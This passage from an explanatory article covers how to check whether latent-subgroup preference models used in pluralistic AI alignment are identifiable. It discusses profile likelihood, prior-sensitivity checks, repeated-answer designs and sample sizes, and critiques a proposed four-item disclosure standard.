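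A solution that attracts 5% of random starts has a 95% chance of turning up at least once in 59 starts. Finding only one solution is weaker evidence than finding two, because a second one may exist but attract very few starts. This check is still needed with more data. Preston and colleagues show that a secondary solution becomes insignificant as the dataset grows, but their result applies to solutions that fit less well than the best one, not to solutions that fit equally well.

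Another check is to generate synthetic data from known parameters and try to recover them. This tests the fitting procedure and shows whether the planned sample is large enough. It can't show that the model is wrong, because the synthetic data are generated from that model.

Random starts find separate solutions, but a *profile likelihood* also shows how well the values between them fit. The analyst fixes the minority's weight at a series of values, refits the other parameters each time and records the fit. In the example, for any weight between −1 and 0, some choice of the other two parameters reproduces all four win rates to within about 0.2 percentage points. With 10,000 answers per pair, the standard error of each win rate is over 0.4 points, so the data can't rule out any weight in this range. The margin of 0.28 from the information matrix was far too narrow. *On structural and practical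 identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) argues that methods based on that matrix have severe shortcomings and proposes the profile likelihood as an alternative.

### Does the answer follow the prior?

In a Bayesian analysis, changing the prior can show which conclusions come from the data. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) raises the prior to a power slightly above or below 1, which strengthens or weakens it, and measures how far the posterior moves. It does the same to the likelihood, which is like having more or less data. The paper's R package, priorsense, does this by reweighting existing posterior samples, so the analyst doesn't have to refit the model.

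They suggest treating a sensitivity score of 0.05 or more as a warning. For a standard normal posterior, a score of 0.05 corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations when the power doubles. If a parameter is sensitive to the prior but barely sensitive to the likelihood, the data contain little information about it relative to the prior.

Suppose an analyst considers only the two solutions above and gives the one with an opposed minority a prior probability of 75%. The data can't change that figure. Squaring both prior probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the posterior probability to 90%, whereas squaring the likelihood leaves it at 75%. This pattern correctly indicates that the data can't distinguish between the two solutions.

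But if the prior is 50/50, squaring it leaves it at 50/50, so the check gives no warning. Kallioinen and colleagues state that power-scaling has no effect on flat priors and that the absence of a warning doesn't rule out other kinds of sensitivity. The analyst should therefore also try priors that favour different answers, such as one that makes a small opposed group likely and one that makes a large indifferent group likely. Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear.

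An analyst also needs to check whether the conclusion about the minority depends on the number of subgroups. Refitting the model with two, three and four subgroups and reporting whether the conclusion holds is more useful than putting a prior on the number and letting the data update it, which may give a misleading result. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that if the assumed model for each component is wrong, the posterior probability of any particular number of components goes to zero as the data grow, so a larger dataset may simply produce more subgroups.

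Some economists avoid choosing a prior where the data can't revise it. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) considers every prior over the parameter values that fit equally well, and evaluates each policy by its worst case among those priors. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) applies the same idea to models of how shocks spread through an economy, and reports the set of posterior medians that different priors would produce. In its study of the oil market, this set was narrow for the effects of a supply shock, so the prior hardly mattered. It also notes that in some other applications, much of the posterior's apparent information came from the prior.

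In the bluntness example, the set of medians for the minority's weight would range from −1 to 0, while the mean weight would be 0.6 under either solution. A paper that reported both would show readers which result came from the data.

### The measurement that decides

The two solutions make different predictions about people who answer the same question twice. Opposed people are consistent, but indifferent people change their answer half the time. The table shows how many people would change their answer, and how many people the developer must ask for the difference to be twice its standard error:

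| Contrast in bluntness | Change their answer if the minority is opposed | Change their answer if the minority is indifferent | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 39.3% | 43.6% | 540 |
| 2 units | 21.0% | 32.6% | 65 |
| 4 units | 3.5% | 22.1% | 20 |

The best pair to repeat is the one on which the rival solutions differ most. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) treats this kind of choice as an optimisation problem. One goal it lists is to maximise the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix, which directs new data towards the least certain combination of parameters.

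A developer might ask 100 people to compare the pair with a contrast of 4 units, then ask them again a few weeks later to reduce the effect of memory. About 4 changed answers would support the solution with an opposed minority, and about 22 would support the one with an indifferent minority. With a cutoff of 11, the chance of choosing the wrong solution is below 1%, whichever of the two is correct. About 13 changed answers would suggest that both solutions are wrong. A population with three subgroups, 70% in favour of bluntness, 10% opposed and 20% indifferent, could produce that result and has the same win rates.

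When there are no specific rival claims to compare, the aim is to estimate persistent disagreement from the covariance between repeated answers. If the pooled win rate is already precise, having about 385 people answer a pair twice gives a 95% margin of error of at most 0.1. The concentration bounds of Saravanan and colleagues need about 3,500 repeated pairs and 14,000 anonymous answers to guarantee the same accuracy, because they don't use the normal approximation.

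If privacy rules prevent a developer from linking a person's answers, a three-way choice can replace the repeated question. Suppose people choose between one blunt response and two equally gentle ones, with a contrast of 4 units between blunt and gentle. Under the usual choice formula, the blunt response wins 77.4% of the time if the minority is opposed to it and 71.2% if the minority is indifferent. About 220 people are enough to distinguish these rates at two standard errors, provided the gentle responses aren't near-copies of each other. Ouaguenouni and colleagues note that using aggregate proportions like these avoids storing individual preferences.

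Confirming a claim about a named group, such as older annotators, requires a sample in which each person's group is known, because repeats and three-way choices can't confirm it. The most informative comparisons are those where the subgroup's model and the pooled model predict different winners, since each answer then favours one model over the other. If the subgroup's model is right 60% of the time on such pairs, about 200 answers give an 80% chance of showing that it beats the pooled model. Taking one answer from each person keeps the answers independent. For a subgroup that is 5% of the population, finding 200 members means screening about 4,000 people.

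A developer with several subgroups to validate must divide the labelling budget between them. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves that if some division meets a minimum standard for every subgroup, then some set of fixed subgroup weights leads to such a division. But the paper's simpler scheme, which has one adjustable parameter, may not include the right weights.

### The proposed disclosure standard

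*Position* asks papers on pluralistic alignment to disclose four things: the composition of the subgroups, the posterior for preferences within each subgroup, the size of the identification gap, and the sensitivity of the results to the prior on the assumed mixture. Authors can compute much of this without knowing anyone's true preferences:

| Item | Without ground truth | With labels or repeated answers |
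|---|---|---|
| Subgroup composition | Only an estimate that depends on the model | Actual shares of recorded groups |
| Within-subgroup posteriors | Available from any Bayesian mixture | A test of whether they are accurate |
| Identification gap | The range of subgroup preferences that fit the data | The error in each subgroup's predicted preferences |
| Prior sensitivity | Fully computable | A check on whether new data reduce it |

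A subgroup's share of the population is simple to report when membership is recorded, as with age bands, but a latent subgroup's share can be as uncertain as its preferences. In the example, the minority could be either 20% or 40% of the population. A reported share should therefore be labeled as a count or a model estimate.

Posteriors within subgroups are useful only when reported alongside the other items. An analyst who explored just one solution could report a narrow posterior for the minority's weight, and readers could not tell that another solution fits equally well.

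The identification gap can mean either a ratio of errors or the range of values that fit the data. In its simulations, *Position* divides the error within subgroups by the aggregate error, which requires the true preferences. Authors can compute this ratio in a simulation or estimate it from a labelled sample, but they can't get it from anonymous comparisons. They can use anonymous comparisons to compute the range of values that fit, such as −1 to 0 for the minority's weight. The range is more useful for most papers, although it depends on the assumed model.

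The easiest check is to see whether the conclusion changes under different priors, which requires no labels. This can show that a conclusion came from the prior, but a conclusion that holds under every prior may still be wrong if the model is wrong. For instance, random clicks can look like a small subgroup with opposing preferences under every reasonable prior.

A paper could therefore disclose all four items and still describe a subgroup that doesn't exist. *Position* claims that its standard would allow audits of whether a method is faithful to subgroups. For latent subgroups, an audit would also require a measurement that doesn't depend on the fitted mixture, such as a result from linked answers, and the four items don't include one.

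The standard appears to have drawn no published replies by October 2026, and no paper seems to have adopted it, but it dates only from that year's ICML. Related proposals partly overlap with it. Wu and Bodhwani ask authors to state whose judgements define success: those of the whole population, a country or a subgroup, which resembles the first item. Mushkani (2026), in a paper for an ICML workshop on pluralistic alignment, proposes a broader framework for making the evidence and governance behind pluralistic AI explicit, but doesn't present it as a validated scoring tool.
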